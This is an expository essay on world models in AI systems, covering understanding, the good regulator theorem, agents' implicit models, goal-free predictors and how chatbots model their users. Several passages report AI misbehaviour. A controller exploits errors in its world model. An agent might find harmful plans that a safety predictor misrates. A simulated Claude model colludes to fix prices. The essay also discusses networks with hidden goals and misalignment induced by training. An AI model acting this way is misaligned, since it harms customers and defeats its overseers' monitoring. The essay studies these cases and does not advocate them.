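For the correct answer, all these cosines are 1. A wrong answer can give a cosine close to 1 for one value of k but a much lower one for another. With 55 + 71, for example, the answer 12 gives 0.998 when k is 1 but −0.61 when k is 40. The rule also works for sums that were not in the network's training data, which a memorised table would not cover.

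This is a clear case of using knowledge flexibly, but within a narrow range, since the network could not switch to an ordinary 12-hour clock without more training. Beckmann and Queloz call such understanding "crystallized" and contrast it with "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new rule on the spot. They reported that language models were worse at this than people, citing the ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few examples. Newer models have made large gains on such puzzles.

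They also found that large models rarely rely on one simple rule. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the last digits. Such a mixture can work well, but poor mechanisms sometimes override good ones. Some language models have a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, yet they are less likely to accept a valid argument if it includes an absurd premise, such as "all vegetations are institutions". Good answers on familiar topics therefore do not show that a model is relying on the argument's logical form.

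Beckmann and Queloz take this as a reason to trust such models less than people, who can override their shortcuts and look for simpler explanations. But Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which people and language models showed much the same bias towards arguments with believable content, so the contrast should not be overstated.

### Why a world model does not show consciousness

A world model does not by itself show that a system is conscious. Probes and interventions can show that a network contains information and uses it, but not that the network experiences anything. A navigation system uses an accurate map, and hardly anyone takes this as a sign that it has experiences. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists also accept that much human reasoning is unconscious, so even sophisticated processing need not involve awareness.

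Inferring consciousness from a world model requires a theory on which modelling the world is enough for experience. The theories that Millière and Buckner discuss all require something else. Some require feedback loops that sustain internal states, or a "global workspace" that shares information among many specialised processes. Others tie consciousness to the workings of living bodies, which would rule it out for any computer program, however good its model.

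Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. They also cite a 2023 assessment that found no obvious technical barrier to building a system with the features that several leading theories require for consciousness. The question is therefore open for future systems, but neither better predictions nor popular opinion will settle it. A survey published in 2024 provides evidence about how people respond to fluent conversation: 67 per cent of American adults thought that ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, and those who used it more often were more inclined to think so.

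### Evidence, theory and the word

In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, researchers in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Because the question left that sense undefined, two researchers who agreed about every experiment could have given opposite answers.

Much of the disagreement is about evidence. Experiments can show whether a model's answers about capitals depend on the facts or on common word pairs, whether it can predict the effect of a change it has never encountered, and whether a rule it has learned still works when the wording changes. The results count even though developers trained the model only to predict tokens. Dismissing them for that reason commits what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy", which is treating the goal of training as a full description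 of what the trained system does.

Other disagreements are about what the word "understanding" means. Two people may agree that a network has a correct rule for clock addition but cannot adapt it to a new clock. If one calls this understanding and the other does not, they may only have different standards for using the word. The same goes for disagreements about whether a mixture of sound rules and shortcuts counts as understanding, and whether unconscious competence does.

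Disputes about reference and consciousness are harder to classify. People who disagree about whether referring to a coconut requires an intention, or whether experience requires a living body, disagree about more than vocabulary. But probes and interventions can't settle these questions without a theory for interpreting the results.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg argue that asking whether a network "understands" its input invites misunderstanding. They suggest that researchers instead ask whether it has a world model in their sense, a question experiments can resolve. This works well for disputes about what a network represents and uses. But their definition covers only the representation of state, so a network could meet it by tracking a lift's position even if it had no model of what cutting the power would do. Explanation and transfer to new buildings need separate tests, and their approach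 does not address conscious comprehension.

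## World models, planning and goals

Researchers have proved a version of the common assumption that a capable agent must have a world model. But a system can have a world model without planning or having goals, although people often assume otherwise. In this debate, "world model" usually means a transition model, not just a state representation.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt to derive a model from competence is the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, presented as a foundation for the study of the brain. A regulator responds to a changing system in order to control some outcome, as a thermostat responds to the weather to control the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby counted regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, and they measured the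 variation by its entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose a thermostat sometimes sets the heating high on cold days and sometimes low, so that the room ends up at either 20 or 17 degrees. Always choosing the setting that leads to the more common of these temperatures would lower the entropy of the outcomes. A regulator that minimises this entropy therefore always produces the same outcome in the same weather. It might still choose at random between two settings that have the same effect, but Conant and Ashby regard this as needless complexity. The simplest successful regulator has one fixed response to each state of the system, and they call such a regulator a model of the system.

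Most people mean much more than this by "model". *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out that the fixed response can be the same for every state, in which case the regulator's behaviour carries no information about the system. A commenter on John Wentworth's *Fixing the good regulator theorem* gives the example of a town whose streets tend to fill with rubbish, where a regulator that does nothing counts as good because the outcome is very predictable. The title of the 1970 paper also overstates its result, since Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some regulators that are not models are equally successful, though more complicated than they need to be. The proof also gives the regulator complete information about the system's current state, so the regulator never has to remember or predict anything.

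Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a more general result by changing what "model" means. They define a good regulator as an agent that, from some starting point, keeps itself and its surroundings within an acceptable range indefinitely. They show that an observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which change consistently as new sensor readings arrive. But the interpretation is partly the observer's choice, and the beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer could interpret a doorstop holding a door open as permanently believing that the door is somewhere a doorstop works.

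Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem is more useful for thinking about AI. In his version, a system must store what it learns before finding out which of many tasks it will face. If every difference in what it could have learned would change the best action in at least one task, it has to store all of those differences. A thermostat can do its single job without a model, but a system that may have to do almost anything in its environment is much less able to do without one.

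### Reading a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem about agents that pursue goals. The theorem applies when the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always observe the current state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. The agent's failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which its chance of reaching a goal may fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best agent would reach a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must reach it at least 72 per cent of the time.

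The theorem applies regardless of how the agent works or was trained, so it covers "model-free" agents, which learn to act without being given a separate transition model. If such an agent stays within its failure rate for all goals up to depth n, a researcher can estimate every transition probability just by giving it goals and recording its first action for each.

The method relies on either-or questions. Suppose button 7 in an old lift works 70% of the time. The researcher gives the agent the goal of going to the ground floor and pressing 7, ten times over. The agent succeeds if it begins by closing the doors and the button works at most k times, or if it begins by sounding the alarm and the button works more than k times. The agent can't influence how often the button works, so its first action amounts to a bet on whether that number will exceed k.

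| k | Chance that the button works at most k times | Chance that it works more than k times | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Sound the alarm |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Sound the alarm |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Close the doors |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Close the doors |

The researcher raises k from zero and notes the value at which the agent switches. A perfect agent switches at 7, and the estimate is (7 − 0.5)/10, or 0.65. With a hundred presses instead of ten, it would switch at 70, and the estimate would be 0.695.

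A less reliable agent's choices give a less precise estimate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may take the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This is true at k = 6 and k = 7, so the agent could switch anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8, and the estimate could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75.

If P is the true probability, the theorem guarantees that

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

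Each press uses two sub-goals, one for pressing the button in the right place and one for getting the required result, and the first action uses one more. A goal of depth n therefore allows (n − 1)/2 presses. The bound is the standard deviation of the share of successes in that many presses, divided by √(1 − δ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at a depth of 51 and 0.033 at a depth of 501. Even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the error at a depth of 501 is at most 0.1. The bound is less informative for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the bound for δ = 0.1 at that depth is about 0.002, twice the probability itself, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about it.

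Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from an agent that is good only at immediate goals, meaning those it must achieve with its first action. To reach floor 7 in one step, an agent needs to know which button is most likely to work, but not whether it works 99 per cent of the time or 30. The main theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1 either, even if the goal takes many steps to reach. The Manhattan taxi network trained on shortest paths had no map that researchers could recover, but it is not a counterexample, because reaching a single destination is a goal of depth 1 and the network was competent only in familiar conditions.

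### Testing and extending the theorem

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

| Steps of experience | Average error, goal depth setting 10 | Setting 50 | Setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
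| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, yet the estimates from the experienced agents were good on average. Deeper questions hardly helped with the least experienced agents, presumably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. The experiment shows that a researcher can read a model from an agent's choices. But because these agents built an explicit model and planned with it, only the theorem, not the experiment, supports the claim that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

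*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, so its answers would reveal nothing. The paper also showed that much simpler questions are enough for agents that do not randomise. An agent that knows the button's true reliability would rather bet on two failures in a row than on ten successes in a row, and would rather bet on the ten successes than on three failures in a row. Those two answers alone place the probability of success between about 0.70 and 0.76.

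The extension to agents that cannot fully observe their environment holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent will eventually reach the right place by wandering at random, so only its first bet requires knowledge. It can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has, because the goals are defined in terms of the true states. If they were defined only in terms of what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need the true probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, since wandering would then be a poor strategy.

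Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved an earlier theorem, in 2024, about agents that adapt to changed environments. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can cope with a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, which specifies what causes what. Suppose a lift's chime and floor light always come on at the same instant. A transition model predicts both, which is enough for any goal in this lift. But if someone removes the bulb, whether the chime still sounds depends on which one triggers the other. Coping with new environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

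These theorems support a stronger inference than accurate prediction alone does, because an agent that can reach many goals must get right the consequences of actions that may never appear in a record of past behaviour. But they don't show that the agent plans. Someone with a perfect model could in principle work out the best action for every goal and situation and write the answers in an enormous table. The table would satisfy the theorem, and a researcher could calculate the transition probabilities from it, although looking up an entry involves no planning. A real agent couldn't store such a table, because the number of possible goals grows exponentially or faster with their depth. It must compute its choices somehow, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it does so by trying out possible futures. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that they prove the policy encodes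 a world model but make no claim about how the agent uses it.

### Learning unfamiliar games

The theorem concerns agents that are already competent in their environment. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether an agent can become competent in a new one. Each task is an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the agent must work out the rules and the aim by playing. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark launched in March 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50 per cent. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

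Scores then rose quickly. By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent, and OpenAI reported 38.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol with its own settings (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 per cent (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026), also on the adapted setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

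According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes from one step to the next, while the adapted one preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. The weights are the same in both. Much of what a model works out about a game is evidently in its working state, and it loses some of this when it has to rely on notes.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons to think that the model learned how the games work. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, which would be hard to do by trial and error. It also wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in its own shorthand. In one game, it recorded the level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of several mechanisms, and matched each operation to the controls that performed it. Marcus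 (2026), a frequent critic of language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model builds symbolic world models, but says that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust this ability is or how the system works.

This is good behavioural evidence of a transition model, part of which is written in plain text. To test directly whether Astra relies on its notes, one could change a rule in them and see whether its next moves change to match. The scores do not satisfy the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem, because each game has its own aim and an agent could win by learning only the mechanics that matter for that aim.

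### Adding a controller to a model

A model by itself does not determine what to do. An agent that plans one step ahead with a transition model chooses the action a that gives the highest value of

Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where s is the current state, the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and V(s′) measures how desirable each one is. The model supplies p, but V has to come from somewhere else. Suppose a lift sticks after 2 per cent of presses of button 7 and 20 per cent of presses of button 9. A passenger who wants to get upstairs would avoid 9, while an engineer who wants to reproduce the fault would press it. They could share exactly the same model of the lift.

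Richens and colleagues describe three related problems, each of which involves working out an agent's model, goal or behaviour from the other two. Planning works out behaviour from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour and a model. Their own method recovers a model from behaviour and goals. A model alone is therefore not enough to determine what a system will do or what its goal is.

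Agents built around a learned world model therefore have a separate part that chooses actions. The 2018 system by Ha and Schmidhuber had three parts, which learned to drive a simulated racing car as follows:

1. A vision network compressed each image of the track into 32 numbers.
2. A recurrent network predicted the next set of numbers from the current set, the latest action and its own memory.
3. A controller turned the 32 numbers and the recurrent network's memory into steering, acceleration and braking.

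The first two parts, which made up the world model, learned from 10,000 runs of random driving and never received the score. Only the controller learned to maximise the score, through an evolutionary method that kept the best of many variants. The controller had 867 weights, compared with about 4.8 million in the world model. The full system averaged 906 points, above the 900 that counts as solving the task. Without the recurrent network's memory, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners, and the average fell to 632.

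The car's controller chose each action by multiplying its inputs by fixed weights, without planning or simulating what would follow from different actions. The recurrent network's memory helped because it already contained information about what was likely to come next. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to a baseball player, who has to swing before there is time to consider alternatives.

The Dreamer systems, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, make more use of prediction. Their world model predicts rewards as well as future internal states. One network, the actor, is trained on sequences that the world model generates, while another, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each state. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Once trained, the actor chooses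 actions directly from the current state, so the generated sequences are used only in training. MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that plays chess and Go, uses its learned model to search through possible futures before each move. Of the three systems, only MuZero plans in the usual sense when choosing an action.

### When the controller exploits the model

Ha and Schmidhuber also trained a controller entirely inside a world model of a game in which monsters throw fireballs and the player has to survive as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. None of this worked in the real game. The controller had found situations in which the model's predictions were wrong, typically because the recorded games contained nothing like those situations.

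Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random so that the controller could not depend on any particular error. They tried several levels of randomness and tested each controller on 100 real games.

| Level of randomness | Average survival inside the model | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
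| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers that did best inside the model did slightly worse in the real game than a player that pressed buttons at random, which survived for 210 steps. At the lowest randomness setting, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Too much randomness also hurt performance, because the simulated game became too hard to learn from.

A world model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well an agent will perform with it. A controller searching for high scores favours actions whose outcomes the model overestimates, so an error that almost never affects ordinary predictions can dominate the results. Accurate prediction on recorded data doesn't rule out such errors, because the data contains few of the unusual situations that the search will reach.

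### A predictor without goals

If models and goals are separable, developers could try to build a very capable model and leave out the goals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, but would not act in the world. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, so that people could block the action if the chance was too high. Richens and colleagues describe such proposals as "essentially world models".

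The proposal is coherent because a system can predict outcomes without preferring any of them. The main objections are that a predictor without goals might not stay that way in use, and that it might not be good enough.

Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little. The racing car needed 867 extra weights. A user could build an agent without training anything, by repeatedly asking the predictor which of several plans was most likely to produce a result they wanted and having a program carry out the answer. The predictor would still have no goals of its own, but the combined system would pursue the user's. The proposal could therefore reduce the risk of an AI pursuing goals that nobody chose, but it would not prevent people from using the predictor for harmful goals.

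A second difficulty is that acting is a good way to learn. Random driving provided enough data for the racing car, but Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder environments to require an agent that explores, because an agent can reach some parts of a world only after it has learned how to get there. People could choose the experiments for a Scientist AI, but this would probably be slower, so competing companies would have a reason to let the system choose.

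The fireball game suggests a problem for the guardrail. A powerful agent searching for plans that the predictor rates as harmless will tend to find harmful plans that it has rated wrongly. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to represent its own uncertainty, which should help because it could then flag unfamiliar plans. Ha and Schmidhuber note that uncertainty estimates reduced but did not eliminate this kind of exploitation in earlier systems. Predictions can also change the events they are about, so even a system that only answers questions has some influence on the world.

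### The assistant as a character

Prediction and goals are harder to separate in language models, because much of what these models learn to predict is the behaviour of people with goals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay by researchers at Anthropic, describes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. An early version of Claude, trained only to predict text, continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To do this well, the model had to represent David's ambition, but it did not need to want the job itself.

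On their account, a chatbot's "Assistant" is a character of the same kind. Training on text produces a network that can simulate a huge range of characters, and further training on conversations refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. The goals in the chatbot's answers belong to that character, roughly as David's ambition belongs to David.

The account explains some otherwise strange results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, it also began to say it wanted to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues suggest that training adjusts the model's picture of what sort of character would give such answers. A character who secretly sabotages a program is probably malicious, but one who writes insecure code on request is just following instructions.

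A goal can have real effects even if it belongs to a character. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise profits and colluded with other sellers to fix prices. Had the business been real, its customers would have paid the higher prices whether the goal belonged to a character or to the network itself. The distinction matters more for predicting what a system will do in new situations. If all the goals belong to the Assistant, then understanding that character should be enough. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities:

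- The network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.
- The network has a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. If developers trained it to keep users engaged, it might learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention, although no character had that aim.
- The network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves them. Marks and colleagues call this the "shoggoth" view, after a fictional monster.

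The evidence does not clearly favour any one of these. Outside the conversation format, trained assistants mostly continue text as a plain predictor would. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without that format, it continued the request as if it were a fragment of a data file, and completed the file. This counts against the idea that the network pursues its own goals in every setting.

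A coin-toss experiment suggests the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message in which a user was tossing a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. A neutral predictor should assign the two results about equal probability, but the model gave heads 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. The same bias appeared across 50 versions of the test and was largely absent from the network before its training as an assistant. The Assistant's preferences had affected a prediction about something the Assistant was neither saying nor doing. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the operating-system view, but it is far from showing that the network has hidden goals.

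Changes in training could shift the balance. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, without human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour does not have to come from a simulated character. Marks and colleagues expect that much more training of this kind would make it easier for a network to develop goals that don't belong to any character. Developers greatly expanded such training in 2025, but Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming less accurate that year.

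## How AI systems model the people who use them

Training a chatbot rewards the network for tracking the user as well as the Assistant, because a good reply depends on who is asking. If Leila asks for a plan to run her first ten kilometres, the right plan depends on her age, health and free time, which she may not have mentioned.

The network's weights hold a model of people in general, including facts such as that beginners often run too far in the first week. When Leila asks for a running plan, that fact applies to her only because she is a beginner. While the network processes her message, its activations may also encode an estimate about Leila herself, such as that she is probably over forty because she mentions a son at university. This is an implicit user model. Nobody wrote it, and it lasts only as long as the working state. If the service saves a note such as "training for a 10 km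 run, sore left knee", that is an explicit user model. Leila can correct the note if the service shows it to her, but she can't see the estimate of her age, even if it changes her plan.

### Reading the user in the activations

Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*, argued that advanced AI systems should have dashboards, as other complicated devices do. They guessed that the most important things to display would often be the system's model of its user and its model of itself. The proposal relied on the assumption that networks contain user models that people can read.

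Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied how LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot with 13 billion weights, models its users. They needed conversations with users whose traits they knew, so they generated 13,900 by having language models play users of a given age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status.

As a check, GPT-4 inferred the traits from the text of the conversations alone. It agreed with the assigned trait 88 per cent of the time for age, 93 per cent for gender and 95 per cent for socioeconomic status. It could not determine a user's education unless the user stated it. A language model can evidently infer a lot about a writer from what they write, much as the chess network inferred players' skill from their moves. But another model had written these users to display the assigned traits, and real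 people display such traits less clearly.

To read the chatbot's estimate, the researchers added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", after the user's last message and trained linear probes on the activations at the end of that sentence. On held-out conversations, the best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. The added sentence prompts the network to work out the trait, so this result alone would not show that it does so in normal use. A second set of probes, trained on activations at the end of the user's message without the added sentence, was right 91 to 96 per cent of the time.

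The researchers then edited the chatbot's activations. For each trait, they asked it 30 questions whose answers might depend on that trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, once with its activations pushed towards each end of the trait. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to match the two answers to the two settings, which random guessing would get right half the time.

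| Trait | Accuracy of the first probes | Successful edits, first probes | Successful edits, second probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 97% |

The first probes read the traits slightly better but changed the answers less reliably, so the best direction for reading a trait is not necessarily the one that most affects the reply. In one example, when asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its representation of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

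The edits are the strongest evidence here. The probes' accuracy is harder to interpret because the words of the conversation may explain much of it, as Garg found for some earlier probing results.

Chen and colleagues also built the dashboard and tested it with 19 people, most of them students or researchers. After six turns of conversation, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average, well below the scores on invented users. Over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. The researchers saw several such cases, in which the estimate was wrong about the person but matched the chatbot's behaviour. An implicit user model can therefore be causal, in the same sense as the Othello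 board, and still be wrong about the user.

### Profiles made of statements

Age and education say little about what someone is trying to do. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe a system that builds a much richer profile in plain English. It works as follows:

1. The software takes screenshots as the user types and clicks, and a model that handles images turns them into a written description.
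2. A filter blocks material that the user would probably not want recorded, such as a banking password.
3. A language model writes statements about the user. Each comes with a reason, the observations that support it and a confidence from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1.
4. A search finds earlier statements on the same subject. It favours recent ones, though some statements go out of date faster than others.
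5. The language model compares the old and new statements, rewrites them and sets a new confidence.

For example, a wedding invitation on the screen supports "User is invited to friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0. The statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets only 0.4, because nothing on the screen shows this.

Revision can change the kind of claim a profile makes. In another example, the system recorded that the user looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and then that the user had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, each with a confidence of 6 out of 10. The revised statement was that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. The revision turned two observations of behaviour into a claim about attention, although the user might have been taking deliberate breaks.

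In the main test, 18 people let the system process their last 200 emails, and each judged ten of its statements. They rated 76 per cent as accurate, including every statement with a confidence of 10. Versions of the system without retrieval, or without retrieval and revision, were about as accurate, at 73 and 74 per cent. The full version's advantage was in how well its confidence matched the truth, which the researchers measured with the Brier score:

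Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the total if the statement is true and 0.64 if it is false. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 without retrieval.

The system's Brier score of 0.17 is a modest result, although Shaikh and colleagues call the system well calibrated. Giving every statement a confidence of 0.76, the overall share that were true, would have scored about 0.18. In a second study, the system watched five people's screens for five days. The participants judged 79 per cent of its statements accurate, but its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that comes from giving every statement a confidence of one half. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true statements, which is safer than too much confidence in false ones.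 But when one participant received a phishing email, the system attributed the interests in it to the participant with fairly high confidence.

People can correct such errors only if they can tell where a statement about them came from. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report from a workshop on personal memory for AI systems, recommends strictly separating what users have said about themselves from what a model has inferred, and letting users see and correct the inferences. Otherwise, the system can treat a passing phase as a permanent trait.

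### One behaviour, several reasons

A profile may describe a person's behaviour correctly and still miss the reason for it. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and so buys only small bags. The pantry detects that the bags always end up empty and starts ordering large ones. It predicts very accurately what the owner will eat, but it leaves the owner worse off because it doesn't account for why the bags were small.

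Some researchers call working backwards from behaviour to an unrecorded mental state an inversion problem. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure only how long a sound takes to return, and turning that into a distance requires a theory of how sound travels through water. Inferring what someone likes from a click also requires a theory, of how mental states produce behaviour, though the click can seem to show the preference directly.

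Suppose Leila opens a video site at one o'clock every morning, and a program correctly predicts this on 95 per cent of nights. She may do it because she enjoys the videos, out of habit, or because she can't sleep.

| Reason | Initial probability | Chance that she opens the site on a given night | Chance that she lay in the dark for an hour first | Suitable help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 50% | 95% | 10% | Better recommendations |
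| Habit | 30% | 95% | 20% | Turning off autoplay |
| Insomnia | 20% | 95% | 80% | Advice about sleep |

Leila is equally likely to open the site on another night under all three explanations, so seeing her do so leaves their probabilities at 50, 30 and 20 per cent. A thousand more such nights would make the program more certain of its prediction but would not change these probabilities. A different kind of observation can change them, such as her bedroom light going off an hour before she opens the site. The three products are then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Dividing each by their sum gives 19 per cent for enjoyment, 22 for habit and 59 for insomnia.

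This calculation depends on the figures of 10, 20 and 80 per cent, which describe how people with each motive behave. They can't be worked out from the record of when Leila opened the site, so they have to come from a model of people in general, which has the same role here as physics has in sonar.

Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook which found that the feed ranked posts from friends of another race or religion lower, even though users said they valued those posts equally. The ranking algorithm had learned from quick, automatic clicks. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same bias.

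Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing automatic behaviour, such as clicking, with more deliberate behaviour, such as reading an article to the end. A company could also survey a small group of users about what they really want and apply the results to similar people. Neither method identifies a motive with certainty, but a system that accounts for two possible reasons for eating Doritos can at least avoid ordering larger bags just because someone finishes them.

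### Inferring the reasons

Psychologists have built formal models of this kind of inference. Baker and colleagues (2017) inferred a person's beliefs, desires and perceptions from how they moved around a small area. Their model assumes that the person plans rationally, and it works backwards to the beliefs and desires that would make the observed path sensible. Its inferences closely matched those of human observers, which shows how people infer each other's mental states but doesn't show that they do so correctly. The assumption of rational planning can also mislead. A model that relies on it would tend to attribute Leila's habit to enjoyment, since a rational person who keeps opening a video site presumably likes the videos.

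In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to look for a user's motives in several days of screenshots. The model groups each day's observations, can put an observation in more than one group, and proposes a motive for each group. It then groups the motives from different days in the same way to find those that recur or conflict. In one example, a user asks ChatGPT to make a paper more theoretical and then complains that the result is "too pretentious". The system infers that she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible.

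Nine people rated these conclusions and statements from Shaikh's older system on scales from −3 to 3. The new conclusions averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, against −0.37 for Shaikh's. They scored lower on accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72. The accuracy difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small can't show that the two systems are equally accurate.

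In a second test, with 12 other people, an AI agent proposed ways to help with their tasks. Proposals based on inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for proposals based only on the context of the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for short-term usefulness. The comparison agent had no profile of the user's general habits, so the test does not show that inferred motives were more useful than a profile like the one Shaikh and colleagues built.

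Some of the system's conclusions were wrong. One was that cooking with friends was in harmful tension with a participant's research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but didn't think this was bad. Another participant had used the system only during her spring break, so its conclusions described her as she was that week.

All these ratings depend on people recognising themselves in a description. One participant said that a therapist would have needed several sessions to reach one of the conclusions. That is some evidence that the conclusion was true, but people also accept plausible stories about themselves that are false. A better test of a proposed motive is whether it predicts what happens when circumstances change. If Leila watches videos because she can't sleep, blocking the site should leave her awake, but if watching is only a habit, she may soon be asleep by midnight.

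### Adding minds to a world model

Someone's next action often depends on a false belief. *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a woman whose mug ends up in a cabinet while she is looking away. A model that tracks only objects predicts that she will go to the cabinet, whereas one that also tracks her belief predicts that she will look where she left the mug. Fei and Zhao therefore propose world models whose state includes what each person believes, wants, feels and considers acceptable. The transition model then has to predict how an action changes these mental states as well as the positions of objects.

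The system uses an existing language model without further training. The model describes the physical and mental state of a scene, then infers what one person in it can see and know. For each of six possible actions, the model predicts the next state and rates it for physical plausibility, consistency with the person's mind and social appropriateness. A fixed rule then selects the highest-rated action.

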